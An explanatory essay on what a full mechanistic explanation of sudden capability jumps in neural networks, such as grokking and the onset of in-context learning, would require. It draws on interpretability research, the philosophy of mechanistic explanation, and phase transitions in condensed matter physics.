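# What a complete mechanistic explanation of a sudden capability jump would need to contain

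## Sudden capability jumps and why finding a circuit does not yet explain them

A sudden capability jump is a rise in a neural network's measured ability that is fast compared with the period before it, along a stated axis such as training time or model size. The two standard examples are delayed generalisation, known as grokking, and the onset of in-context learning in language models. Both occur in networks small enough to analyse in detail, and researchers have found at least some of the internal machinery that produces each ability, but finding that machinery mostly does not explain the jump.

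A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. At each training step, an algorithm compares the network's predictions on a batch of examples with the right answers, computes a single number for how wrong they were (the loss), and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Researchers hold back some examples to test the network on material it never trained on. They also save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. One number, the seed, determines the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights, so researchers can get another run of the same experiment by changing the seed.

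### The two standard cases

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to fill in arithmetic tables. One table was addition modulo 97, where you subtract 97 from any total of 97 or more, so 60 + 50 gives 13. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate its size or order. They trained the network on part of the table and tested it on the rest, where random guessing gets about one answer in 97 right.

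Their most dramatic run trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. Accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, there was very little sign of generalisation until about step 100,000, and accuracy was nearly perfect only near step 1,000,000. The loss on this held-out half rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall. Power and colleagues chose the settings of this run to show how late generalisation can begin, so a thousandfold delay is not typical. Delayed generalisation was nevertheless common across their operations when the training set was close to the smallest that allowed any generalisation. With more data, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y, the network memorised the training examples but never generalised in the time allowed, even when trained on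 95 per cent of the table.

Grokking, then, is generalisation to unseen data that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data.

In-context learning is a model's use of information or examples in the prompt to do better on a task, with no change to its weights. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) describe it in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* as picking up and applying new associations from the input alone. For example, a model can use this ability to translate an English word into French after seeing a few other English words with their French translations in the prompt.

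*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses a more general measure of how much a model benefits from earlier text. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict each token from the ones before it. A model that uses earlier text should predict better late in a passage than early on, so the paper compares the loss on the 500th token with the loss on the 50th. Early in training the gap was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it widened to about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there until the end. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so a gap of 0.4 nats means this probability was typically about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Before the gap widened, the factor was below 1.2.

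The gap was about the same in models of very different sizes, as long as they had more than one layer. The event appears as a small bump on the ordinary loss curve.

Olsson and colleagues compared the models' predictions on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book before and after the window. The models had begun to predict that earlier sequences would repeat. This made them much better at predicting the last piece of "The Dursleys", a phrase that comes up several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

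### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network computes its outputs. As in other sciences, a mechanism consists of parts, what they do, and how they are organised to produce a behaviour. A transformer's parts include attention heads. At each position in a text, an attention head weights the earlier positions by importance and brings information forward from the ones that matter. A circuit is a set of parts, and the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation.

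Researchers test a proposed circuit by interfering with it. In ablation, they remove or disable a component to see what changes. In activation patching, they replace an internal quantity in one run of the model with its value from another run or another checkpoint. Suppose a network is working out 3 + 5, and researchers overwrite the output of one attention head with the value the same head had for 3 + 6. If the answer moves from 8 to 9, that head was carrying information about the second number. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a circuit necessary if the behaviour degrades without it and sufficient if the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour. Few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient at once, and according to the survey, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour.

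Both standard examples of a sudden capability jump have unusually well-documented circuits, but these circuits don't fully explain the jumps. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the full algorithm that small transformers learn for modular addition, which turns adding into rotation about a circle. Olsson and colleagues tied in-context learning to induction heads, which are attention heads that find a previous occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

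### Two meanings of "emergence"

The usual word for a jump is "emergence", and it causes trouble because people use it for two different things.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In the paper's graphs, performance stays near chance across a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply. For three-digit addition, a common example, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites accuracies of 1 per cent for a model with 6 billion weights, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. Some of this steepness may come from how people score the answers, though this is disputed (see Step 1). Wei and colleagues acknowledged that there were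 few compelling explanations of why abilities appear in this way.

Krakauer and colleagues cite those figures to object to the usage. They argue that in the study of complex systems, emergence means that a system has reorganised in a way that allows a new and often much smaller description, one that predicts the system's behaviour without the microscopic details. Their example is a fluid, which can be described by a few bulk quantities such as pressure instead of the position and momentum of every molecule. This definition doesn't require the change to be abrupt.

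Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, conclude that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the physicists' sense. In grokking, for example, test scores jumped suddenly, but when Nanda and colleagues followed the arithmetic circuit through training, they found that it grew gradually and that the network afterwards shed the components it had used for memorising. Berti and colleagues note that most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue remain untested for an internal mechanism, so for most jumps in large language models nobody knows what changed inside the network. It is therefore clearer to call the abrupt rise a jump and to keep "emergence" for the appearance of a new description.

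### Explaining an ability and explaining its arrival

Suppose a team has found the circuit for some ability in a finished network, and the circuit passes every test. The team now knows how the network does the task, but not why the network couldn't do it earlier, why the ability came suddenly, why it came at that point, or whether another run would go the same way. Olsson and colleagues compare their jump to the melting of ice, which is a useful comparison here too. The arrangement of molecules in ice explains why it is hard, but you couldn't learn from a diagram of that arrangement that water freezes at zero degrees.

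A circuit sometimes helps explain why a model lacked an ability earlier. An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer, so an ordinary one-layer network cannot form one, and Olsson and colleagues saw no jump in their one-layer models. Wei and colleagues similarly suggest that a task requiring a certain number of sequential steps may need a network with at least roughly that many layers. But these arguments only identify networks that cannot have the ability. A two-layer model has both layers from the first training step, yet it shows little in-context learning for about 2.5 billion tokens. The grokking network at step 1,000 already has as many weights as it will ever have. It has also fitted its training data almost perfectly, so it is somewhat puzzling that it changes any further.

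The circuit also doesn't explain why the jump was sudden. The same circuit could have formed quickly or slowly during training, and grokking shows that a circuit can form gradually even when test scores rise sharply.

The timing of the jump is no easier to explain. Olsson and colleagues looked for a scheduled change in the training recipe that coincided with their window, such as a change in the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and found none. So the timing had to come from the training process itself, and nothing in a finished induction head explains why the jump came at 2.5 billion tokens rather than 20 billion.

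Most circuit analysis examines a single model, and often a single checkpoint, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position*, an argument for studying how training produces what models do. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, they typically do not know whether the next size up has it, or whether the same model trained with a different seed would have it.

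Biderman and colleagues distinguish between asking what computations a model performs and asking why those computations developed. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) likens the study of a finished model to anatomy and the study of how its mechanisms form to embryology. Barez and colleagues agree that most interpretability research studies finished models.

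Barez and colleagues explain why ablation, though a causal experiment, does not establish that a circuit's formation caused an ability to develop. Ablating an induction head in the final model shows only that the model needs the head at that checkpoint. Components can swap roles during training while the ability persists. A network might therefore acquire an ability by one route and later depend on another, and ablating the final model would not reveal the change.

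Researchers who study only the finished network can also misjudge what its parts are for. Interpretability researchers once had hopes for neurons that respond to only one class of input, because these neurons are easy to interpret. Biderman and colleagues recount later work that found first that these neurons damage performance, and then that they are left over from early training, which nobody could have seen in the final weights.

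Sudden jumps matter for safety because developers and regulators rely on tests, and a test covers only the model tested. Barez and colleagues argue that if a small increase in training or size can bring a new ability, then tests of intermediate checkpoints give limited assurance about the final model, and trends from smaller models reveal only a limited amount about larger ones. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of models that suddenly become able to find and exploit critical software flaws, which would be harder to handle than if the ability arrived predictably. Internal signals might give warning before test scores do, but nearly all the evidence for them so far is retrospective. Researchers analyse the completed mechanism, derive a measure from it, and then apply that measure to saved checkpoints. Predicting the next jump would require knowing what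 made the last one sudden and what determined its timing.

The account begins with what philosophers of science ask of a mechanistic explanation, because what a full answer must contain is partly a philosophical question. It then draws on condensed matter physics, since physicists have long experience of explaining abrupt changes in systems with very many parts. Six requirements follow from these two fields. Six steps then take the requirements in order, using modular addition as the worked example for finding a mechanism and in-context learning for showing that the mechanism's formation caused the jump. The last two sections cover large language models and give a verdict on current explanations.

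## What philosophers of science ask of a mechanistic explanation

In the middle of the twentieth century, many philosophers of science thought of an explanation as an argument that derives the thing to be explained from laws of nature and starting conditions. But some derivations that fit this account don't explain anything. You can derive a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. A falling barometer lets you predict a storm without explaining it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses both cases to argue that explanation is tied more closely to causes than to prediction. By the same reasoning, a formula that correctly predicted the training step at which a network will generalise would not yet explain why it generalises then.

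Towards the end of the twentieth century, philosophers known as the new mechanists developed an alternative account of explanation by studying how biologists and neuroscientists explain things. Interpretability researchers also explain a system by breaking it into parts, so this account is a natural source of standards for their explanations.

### Parts, activities and organisation

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. A description needs both the entities, which are the parts, and the activities, which are what the parts do. For example, a list of penicillin's ingredients would leave out what it does to cure pneumonia.

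One example is the action potential, the brief electrical pulse a neuron uses to send a signal. Its parts include the cell membrane, sodium and potassium ions, and channels, which are proteins that let particular ions through the membrane. At rest, the inside of the cell is negative relative to the outside. If the voltage rises past a threshold, sodium channels open and positive sodium ions flow in. This raises the voltage further, which opens more sodium channels. Within about a millisecond the voltage peaks, the sodium channels shut, and potassium ions flow out through channels that open more slowly, bringing the voltage back down. The timing matters as much as the parts, because if the potassium channels opened as quickly as the sodium channels, the two flows could largely cancel out.

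Organisation distinguishes a mechanism from a heap. A clock stops working if you rearrange its parts, whereas the mass of a sandpile is the sum of the masses of its grains, however they are arranged.

Machamer, Darden and Craver also require continuity. If you write a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow has to stand for an activity, and the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can say what that activity is.

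Later definitions are looser. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), most mechanists now require only parts whose activities and interactions are responsible for the phenomenon. A process that happens only once can qualify, and the parts need not be in one place. Both changes make the definition easier to apply to neural networks, since each training run happens only once and a circuit often spans several layers.

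### What an ability consists of and where it came from

The philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished two kinds of causal explanation in 1984. A constitutive explanation describes the mechanism underlying a phenomenon, and an etiological explanation gives its causal history. When a balloon expands, the etiological explanation might be that somebody heated it, while the constitutive explanation is that the gas molecules inside now move faster and hit the rubber harder.

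Explaining how a capacity works can involve quite different things from explaining how it develops. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory for events. An explanation of how people store such memories describes working parts of the brain, while an explanation of how children develop the capacity may include their interactions with their parents.

A capability jump raises both the constitutive and the etiological question. The rotation algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found answers the constitutive question for modular addition. An answer to the etiological question must describe training, and it may include factors that aren't present in the finished network, such as the amount of training data.

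Nanda and colleagues also proposed three phases of grokking: the network memorises, then the circuit forms, then a cleanup removes the memorising components. *ExPLAIND* (2025) revises this account. In its version, the network moves from memorising to forming a pipeline of internal representations, and then the embedding (which turns input symbols into lists of numbers) aligns with the decoder (which turns the network's internal numbers into an answer). The two accounts differ on what happens late in training, when test accuracy jumps.

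Both also raise the question of what the arrows between stages represent. A list of training phases in the right order could be as uninformative as saying that Wednesday follows Tuesday, since no mechanism turns one day into the other. The list becomes an explanation when each arrow stands for something specific that training does to the weights.

An etiological explanation can still include little detail about how the cause produces its effect. Smoking explains many cases of lung cancer, even for someone who doesn't know what smoke does to cells. Similarly, Power and colleagues found that networks with more training data generalise with little or no delay. This partly explains the delay in networks with less data, whether or not anyone knows what the circuit looks like.

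### How to tell whether a part belongs to the mechanism

A brain or a network contains many parts that have nothing to do with a given behaviour. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed a test for sorting them, called mutual manipulability. As Krickel, de Bruin and Douw (2023), in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations*, set it out, a part's activity belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if it meets three conditions:

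- The activity takes place within the behaving system, as part of the behaviour.
- You can change the behaviour by changing the activity.
- You can change the activity by changing the behaviour, which usually means giving the system an input that engages it.

For an induction head, you would disable it and see whether the model gets worse at using earlier text. Then you would give the model a passage that repeats itself and see whether the head starts attending to the token that followed the current one last time.

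Testing in each direction catches mistakes that testing in the other misses. Stopping someone's heart would stop them remembering, but asking them to remember something barely changes their heartbeat, so the heart is not part of the mechanism of memory. Conversely, a component might respond strongly to repeated text, yet removing it might make no difference to the model's predictions.

Philosophers have criticised the test heavily. In a clean experiment, researchers change one thing and observe another, but nobody can change what a whole system does without also changing what its parts do. Critics such as Michael Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini conclude that the usual logic of causal experiments does not apply to the test. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), reply that the test provides evidence that a part belongs to a mechanism,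 but does not define what belonging means. On their view, a part belongs if it lies on the causal path from the system's input to its output. This view suits neural networks well, because researchers can read every intermediate quantity and overwrite it by activation patching.

Even in this form, the test only supports constitutive claims. To test an etiological one, researchers have to interfere with training.

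### Sketches and complete mechanisms

The philosopher Lindley Darden calls an incomplete account of a mechanism a sketch. It names some of the parts and activities and covers the gaps with filler terms, such as "activate" or "inhibit", that stand in for something nobody has identified yet. Scientists explaining the action potential once used "channel" as a filler term, amid some scepticism, before they knew what a channel was. In accounts of capability jumps, "a representation forms" can also be a filler term.

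Darden calls a short account of a mechanism a schema if the missing details can be filled in on request. "DNA → RNA → protein" is a schema because it leaves out nearly all the detail, but a biologist can explain each arrow. If nobody can supply the missing details, the account is a sketch.

A detailed account can also be wrong. Mechanists distinguish an account of how a system could work from an account of how it actually works, at least accurately enough for the purpose at hand. A programmer could write several algorithms for addition modulo 97 that a network might use, but only experiments on the network can show which one it does use.

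It is hard to show that a mechanistic explanation leaves nothing out. *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations* (Baetu, 2015) proposes using mathematical simulation to do this. If a model built only from the known features of the mechanism reproduces the phenomenon, there is reason to think those features are enough to produce it.

### Which details are relevant

Some critics, including the philosopher of physics Robert Batterman, accuse mechanists of wanting every detail. Craver and David Kaplan replied in 2020 that a complete explanation contains all the relevant details and no others. Which details are relevant depends on a contrast, because you always explain why a phenomenon is one way rather than another.

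Krickel and Matej Kohár turned this idea into a procedure. Suppose you want to know why a neuron's action potential peaks at 30 millivolts rather than higher. You would:

1. Identify the mechanism that produces the actual pulse.
2. Identify the mechanisms that would produce a higher peak.
3. Pick out the one among them that is most similar to the actual mechanism.
4. List the differences between these two, and keep only those that hold for every mechanism with a higher peak.

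The differences that remain on the list are the explanation. Krickel and colleagues admit that this is an ideal and that practice is messier, but it shows why fully understanding a circuit can still leave a jump unexplained. For example, the question might be why a network generalised long after it had fitted its training data, rather than at about the same time. The natural comparison is a network that learned the same task from more data and generalised without the delay. If both networks end up with the same circuit, the circuit is not one of the differences between them, so it cannot explain the delay, however well anyone understands it. The same circuit may still completely explain why the network answers 13 rather than 12.

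The procedure can also yield very abstract answers. One hypothesis is that a signal spreads from one group of neurons to another, rather than dying out, because the two groups are synchronised, which makes the receiving neurons excitable when the signal arrives. This explanation omits the number of neurons and the lengths of their fibres, because they vary both among the cases where the signal spreads and among those where it doesn't.

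Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argued in 2013 that abstraction often makes an explanation work. A diagram can leave out what the parts are made of and show only how they are connected. Levy later stressed that some patterns of connection recur in very different systems and behave similarly in each. Many mechanists agree. Boone and Piccinini, in *Mechanistic Abstraction*, hold that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation leaves details out. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the picture of the detail-obsessed mechanist a caricature, though at least some of its authors concede that scientists often pile up microscopic data that explains very little.

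### The standard applied to neural networks

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that once AI systems are complex enough, researchers should study them the way biologists study organisms. In their account, researchers break a behaviour down into sub-functions (decomposition), assign each sub-function to a part of the system (localisation), and build the system back up from what they have learned (recomposition).

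Their main example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Olah's team found neurons that seemed to detect curves and traced their connections back towards the input. The resulting circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 weights, but its plan is simple. Early neurons detect small oriented edges, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and the last combine those into full curves.

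The team then tried to disprove its account of the circuit by testing whether the neurons recognised only a limited set of curved objects rather than curves in general. In artificial images, the neurons responded to curves whatever their colour and whether or not the shapes were filled in. One of the researchers also set the weights of a new network by hand, following the account, and its responses closely matched those of the original. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, one that a false account would probably have failed. It comes close to what Baetu asks for. The account is about as good a constitutive explanation as the field has produced, but setting weights by hand does not show how training arrived at the original ones.

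Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A mathematical philosophy of explanations in mechanistic interpretability* (2025) that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. If so, it makes sense to ask how faithful a proposed explanation is, meaning how well it fits the model itself. This standard applies to networks the mechanists' demand that an explanation show how a system actually works.

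Neither work is mainly about sudden change. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, comes closer, since its two cases are in-context learning and grokking. It observes that researchers explain language models in several ways, including through circuits, training dynamics and statistical learning theory, without a clear account of how these differ, so it classifies explanations along four axes: level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. The last two matter most for a jump. An account of one trained network and an account of many training runs may both be correct but answer different questions, so researchers who defend one against the other may not actually disagree.

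### Abruptness and similarity between systems

Under the mechanist standard, an explanation of a jump must identify the working parts, describe their organisation, and include experiments showing that the parts matter. The standard gives much less guidance on why a change is abrupt. A mechanism can explain abruptness. The action potential, for example, is sudden because of feedback, as each channel that opens makes others more likely to open. But nothing in the definition of a mechanism requires a researcher to look for feedback or any other cause of abruptness. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a related worry, that someone can know all the parts of a system and how they connect and still miss how they behave together over time.

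Krickel and colleagues discuss Alzheimer's disease, in which some patients show cognitive deficits while others at the same stage do not. One hypothesis is that hubs, the brain regions with the most connections, at first compensate for damage elsewhere. On this hypothesis, their load grows as the damage spreads until they are overloaded, and the decline is then abrupt. A 2017 study by Yu and colleagues modelled the brain as a network of 90 regions and found that the regions most central in healthy people were the most disrupted in patients. Patients with less central hubs also had worse cognitive scores. These findings are correlational, so the claim that hub overload causes the decline still needs testing.

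The explanation mentions no particular neurons or connections, which differ from patient to patient. Krickel and colleagues argue that listing them would add nothing, and this seems right for the contrast between patients with and without deficits. But their procedure only identifies what the cases have in common, and doesn't explain why brains that differ in so many other ways decline in the same way.

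Batterman and Collin Rice think this needs a different sort of explanation, one that shows why a phenomenon would occur under almost any arrangement of the parts. Philosophers still disagree about whether such explanations are compatible with the mechanist standard. The same problem arises with Olsson and colleagues' language models, because a separate circuit diagram for each model would not explain why size made so little difference to in-context learning.

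## What condensed matter physics and multiscale modelling add, and the resulting six requirements

Physicists knew every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in certain cold materials, about 30 years before anyone explained it. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) used this delay to separate reductionism, the belief that everything, including the human mind, obeys the same simple laws, from the belief that somebody who knew those laws could use them to work out how everything behaves. Anderson accepted reductionism but thought the second belief fails for large and complicated systems, because they have properties that nobody could find by extrapolating from a few particles. Researchers are in a similar position with neural networks. They know exactly what arithmetic each part performs and how training adjusts the weights, but they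 still cannot explain most capability jumps.

Anderson's simplest example is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The laws of physics don't favour either way up, and the nitrogen passes through the base about 30 billion times a second, turning the pyramid inside out. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape but weighs twice as much and turns inside out at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has seen it turn at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never turns inside out. The same symmetrical laws govern all four molecules, but a chemist describing sugar can ignore the symmetry, unlike one describing ammonia. Anderson calls this broken symmetry.

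In very large systems, the symmetry can also break abruptly as conditions change. This is a phase transition, and physicists have explained many such transitions in detail.

### A sharp onset from a smooth rule

A bar of iron loses its magnetism when heated above about 770 degrees Celsius and can regain it as it cools. In the usual simplified picture, each atom is a tiny magnet, called a spin, that points either up or down. Neighbouring spins tend to line up, and heat knocks them out of line. The magnetisation, *m*, is the share of spins pointing up minus the share pointing down, so it is 0 when the two shares are equal and 1 when all the spins point up.

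Mean-field theory simplifies the picture further by replacing each spin's actual neighbours with the average of the whole magnet. Each spin then responds to *m*, and *m* is itself the average of the spins. The two are consistent only if

*m* = tanh(*m* Tc/T)

Here T is the temperature measured from absolute zero, and Tc is a constant that is larger when the spins influence each other more strongly. Tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve. Its output is almost equal to its input when the input is small, and levels off at 1 for large positive inputs and −1 for large negative ones.

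You can solve the equation by guessing a value of *m*, working out the right-hand side, and feeding the result back in. At 1.1 Tc, a guess of 0.5 gives 0.43, which gives 0.37, and the values keep shrinking towards 0. At 0.9 Tc, a guess of 0.1 gives 0.111, which gives 0.122, and the values keep growing until they settle at about 0.53.

| Temperature | Magnetisation |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Tc | 0 |
| 0.999 Tc | 0.05 |
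| 0.99 Tc | 0.17 |
| 0.9 Tc | 0.53 |
| 0.5 Tc | 0.96 |

The equation changes smoothly with temperature, even at Tc. When *m* is small, each round of the calculation multiplies it by roughly Tc/T. Above Tc this multiplier is less than 1, so a chance imbalance between up and down spins shrinks to zero. Below Tc it is more than 1, so an imbalance grows by making more spins line up, until the curve levels off. A smooth change in the multiplier from 0.99 to 1.01 is therefore enough to make an imbalance grow instead of shrink.

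Temperature is the control parameter here, the quantity someone varies to cause the transition. Magnetisation is the order parameter, a coarse quantity that is zero on one side of the transition and clearly non-zero on the other. The choice of order parameter matters, because someone watching a single spin would hardly notice the transition. Above Tc, a spin points up half the time. At 0.99 Tc, in a magnet that has settled on up, it points up about 59 per cent of the time. The equation is symmetric between up and down, so 0.53 and −0.53 are both solutions, but any particular magnet ends up with only one of them, which is another example of broken symmetry.

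As the magnet cools below Tc, its magnetisation rises continuously from zero, but very steeply, roughly as the square root of 3(1 − T/Tc). The corner in this curve at Tc is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large magnet, because random fluctuations round it off in a finite one. Every neural network is finite, so a jump in a network can be very steep but cannot be a phase transition in the strict mathematical sense.

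A mechanist could describe this magnet by listing the spins, their interactions and their arrangement, but that description would be true both above and below Tc. To explain the sudden onset, the mechanist would also need to show that the feedback between the spins becomes strong enough to sustain itself.

### Why fluids and magnets behave alike

Water in a sealed container can exist as liquid and vapour at once, with the liquid much denser. As the temperature rises, the two densities approach each other, and at 647 kelvin (374 degrees Celsius) the difference vanishes. Above this critical point there is only one kind of fluid. The difference in density is therefore an order parameter, like magnetisation. In carbon dioxide, it vanishes at 304 kelvin. *Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman, 2017) describes a 1945 plot by E. A. Guggenheim of data from eight fluids. When Guggenheim divided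 each fluid's temperatures and densities by their values at its critical point, the data from all eight fell on a single curve.

Near the critical point, the order parameter is proportional to the distance from the critical temperature raised to a power called the critical exponent. In mean-field theory the exponent is 1/2, which gives the square root above. Batterman gives values of 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon, 0.359 for superfluid helium and 0.315 for a standard three-dimensional model of a magnet, and treats these as the same within experimental error. For a two-dimensional model magnet, the exponent is 1/8.

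Mean-field theory explains why the onset is sharp but gets its shape wrong. If you move ten times closer to the critical temperature, the theory predicts the order parameter shrinks by a factor of 3.2, but in carbon dioxide it shrinks by a factor of about 2.2. The error comes from replacing every spin's neighbours with an average. Near the critical point, a fluid contains droplets of vapour inside larger droplets of liquid, inside still larger droplets of vapour, and so on up to the size of the container, so no single average represents it well.

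It is odd that the exponent should be so similar in a fluid and a magnet, whose parts have little in common. The explanation comes from a mathematical technique called the renormalization group. The version that the physicist Leo Kadanoff devised works on a grid of spins as follows:

1. Divide the grid into blocks. A grid of 81 spins, for example, makes 9 blocks of 9.
2. Replace each block with a single spin that points the way most of its members point.
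3. Shrink the picture so that the new spins are as far apart as the old ones were.
4. Work out how strongly the new spins would have to influence each other to behave as the blocks did.
5. Repeat with the new grid.

Each round turns one model magnet into another with less detail and slightly different interaction strengths. At the critical point there are patches of every size, so the picture looks much the same after each round. The interaction strengths settle on values, called a fixed point, that further rounds don't change. Systems that start with different interactions can arrive at the same fixed point, because most of the differences between them shrink with every round. Such systems belong to the same universality class, and physicists can calculate the exponent from how the procedure behaves near the fixed point.

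Something similar happens when you average many dice rolls or many coin tosses. Although a die has six faces and a coin has two, both averages follow a bell curve because averaging removes nearly everything that distinguishes them.

The two features that survive the procedure are the system's number of spatial dimensions and the symmetry of its order parameter. If you make each spin in a model magnet also influence the spins one place further away, the critical temperature changes but the exponent stays the same. If you instead let the spins point in any direction, rather than only up or down, the symmetry changes and so does the exponent.

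Universality therefore covers only some of what happens at a transition. The critical temperatures of water and carbon dioxide differ by more than 340 degrees because their molecules differ. Similarly, an explanation of the general shape of a capability jump might apply to many networks without predicting when the jump will happen in any of them, because the timing could depend on details the explanation leaves out.

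### Whether irrelevance needs its own explanation

Batterman distinguishes two questions about rainbows. One is why a particular rainbow has bands of a certain width and brightness, and the answer may involve the particular raindrops. The other is why all rainbows have the same pattern although the drops differ from one shower to the next. Explaining every rainbow separately, drop by drop, would not tell you why the differences between the drops don't matter. Batterman quotes the physicist Michael Fisher making a similar point. Fisher thought that even if a huge computer solved the basic equations of quantum mechanics for a fluid and produced the right exponent, nobody would yet understand why the exponent depends only on dimension and symmetry.

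Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, extend this into a claim about explanation in general. A minimal model is drastically simplified, such as a grid of up-or-down spins that stands in for a fluid. They argue that the model explains the fluid's behaviour because we can show that the details separating the two are irrelevant, not because the two share features. They consider this a different kind of explanation from describing a mechanism or citing causes.

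Marc Lange replied in 2015 that the minimal model explains because it shares the fluid's dimension and symmetry. Alexander Reutlinger also holds that citing such shared features is enough. Batterman answers that this leaves out why these features are the important ones, which the renormalization group shows.

Mechanists can agree with Lange without changing their standard. If a complete explanation contains all and only the relevant details, then the renormalization group is a method for discovering which details are relevant, and those details provide the explanation. Many philosophers believe that renormalization group explanations are non-causal, but Sullivan disputes this in *Universality Caused*.

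This disagreement has limited practical effect. Anyone who says that only dimension and symmetry matter needs grounds for ruling out everything else. Batterman counts those grounds as part of the explanation, while Lange could count them as evidence for it. On either view they are needed, and a list of the system's parts doesn't provide them.

Alexander Franklin argues that Kadanoff's block method fails to explain universality and that a more abstract version of the renormalization group succeeds. The abstract version starts from an equation written in terms of the order parameter. Batterman objects that this equation already omits the microscopic differences between systems, so anyone who starts from it has assumed that they don't matter. The same problem could arise if a researcher wrote a simple equation in two or three variables that fit the training curves of many networks. The fit would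 be useful, but it wouldn't explain why the same equation works for all of them.

A related dispute is whether emergence depends on infinite limits. The block procedure can go on for ever only in an infinite system, and Batterman argues that physicists cannot locate the fixed points without that idealisation. Real fluids are finite, but near the critical point they start close to the infinite case, so they follow nearly the same path for a while. Some philosophers have concluded that emergence therefore does depend on infinite limits and cannot follow from a theory of finitely many parts.

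Three replies weaken that conclusion. Jeremy Butterfield argued in 2011 that emergence, understood as new and robust behaviour, is compatible with deriving that behaviour from the theory of the parts. The magnet is an example, since its magnetisation follows from a rule about spins, yet no single spin has one. John Norton distinguishes between calculating the value a property approaches as a system grows, which is an ordinary approximation, and claiming that an infinite system exists for the theory to describe. He thinks physicists need only the approximation. Franklin and Eleanor Knox point to phonons, which are packets of vibration that travel through a crystal much like particles. Physicists can derive phonons from the motions of finitely many atoms, and phonons still allow explanations that nobody could give atom by atom. These replies help anyone studying networks, since it would be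 hard to say what an infinite version of a particular language model is.

### Connecting atoms to a steel beam

Phase transitions are a special case because near a critical point no length matters more than any other. In most materials, such as the steel in a beam, different features matter at different lengths, and Batterman (2011), in *The Tyranny of Scales*, describes how hard it is to connect them.

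At the smallest scale, steel is a regular lattice of iron and carbon atoms. At a larger scale, it consists of small crystals called grains, with boundaries between them, tiny cracks, and regions with different crystal structures. At the scale of a bridge, it looks uniform. Engineers calculate how a beam will bend with equations that treat steel as a continuous material without atoms or grains, and these equations work very well. But they need one number from outside the equations, Young's modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists stretching and squeezing.

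Engineers usually measure Young's modulus in a laboratory. In *Steel and bone*, Batterman and Green argue that calculating it from the atomic lattice alone would give the wrong value, because a model of the lattice contains no cracks or grain boundaries. The beam equations don't contain them either. Information about these features is found between the atomic scale and the scale of the whole beam, at what Batterman and Green call the mesoscale.

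To calculate a beam's stiffness, materials scientists use a representative volume element, a block of material large enough to hold a typical sample of grains and cracks but small enough to count as a single point of the beam. They describe its contents statistically, for example by how often both ends of a short line dropped at random into the block land in the same kind of material. Then they look for an imaginary uniform material that would respond to loads as the block does, and use its stiffness in the beam equations. These equations can succeed while ignoring grains because such a uniform material exists.

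Simple averages often aren't enough. In a material that is half heat conductor and half insulator, heat flows easily if the conductor forms continuous layers, but very little gets through if it forms separate islands, even though the proportions are the same. Batterman and Green discuss the spongy bone inside the top of the thigh bone. As people age, its network of struts becomes more open, which makes a fracture more likely even if the bone's overall density hasn't changed. Density alone is therefore the wrong coarse variable for assessing fracture risk.

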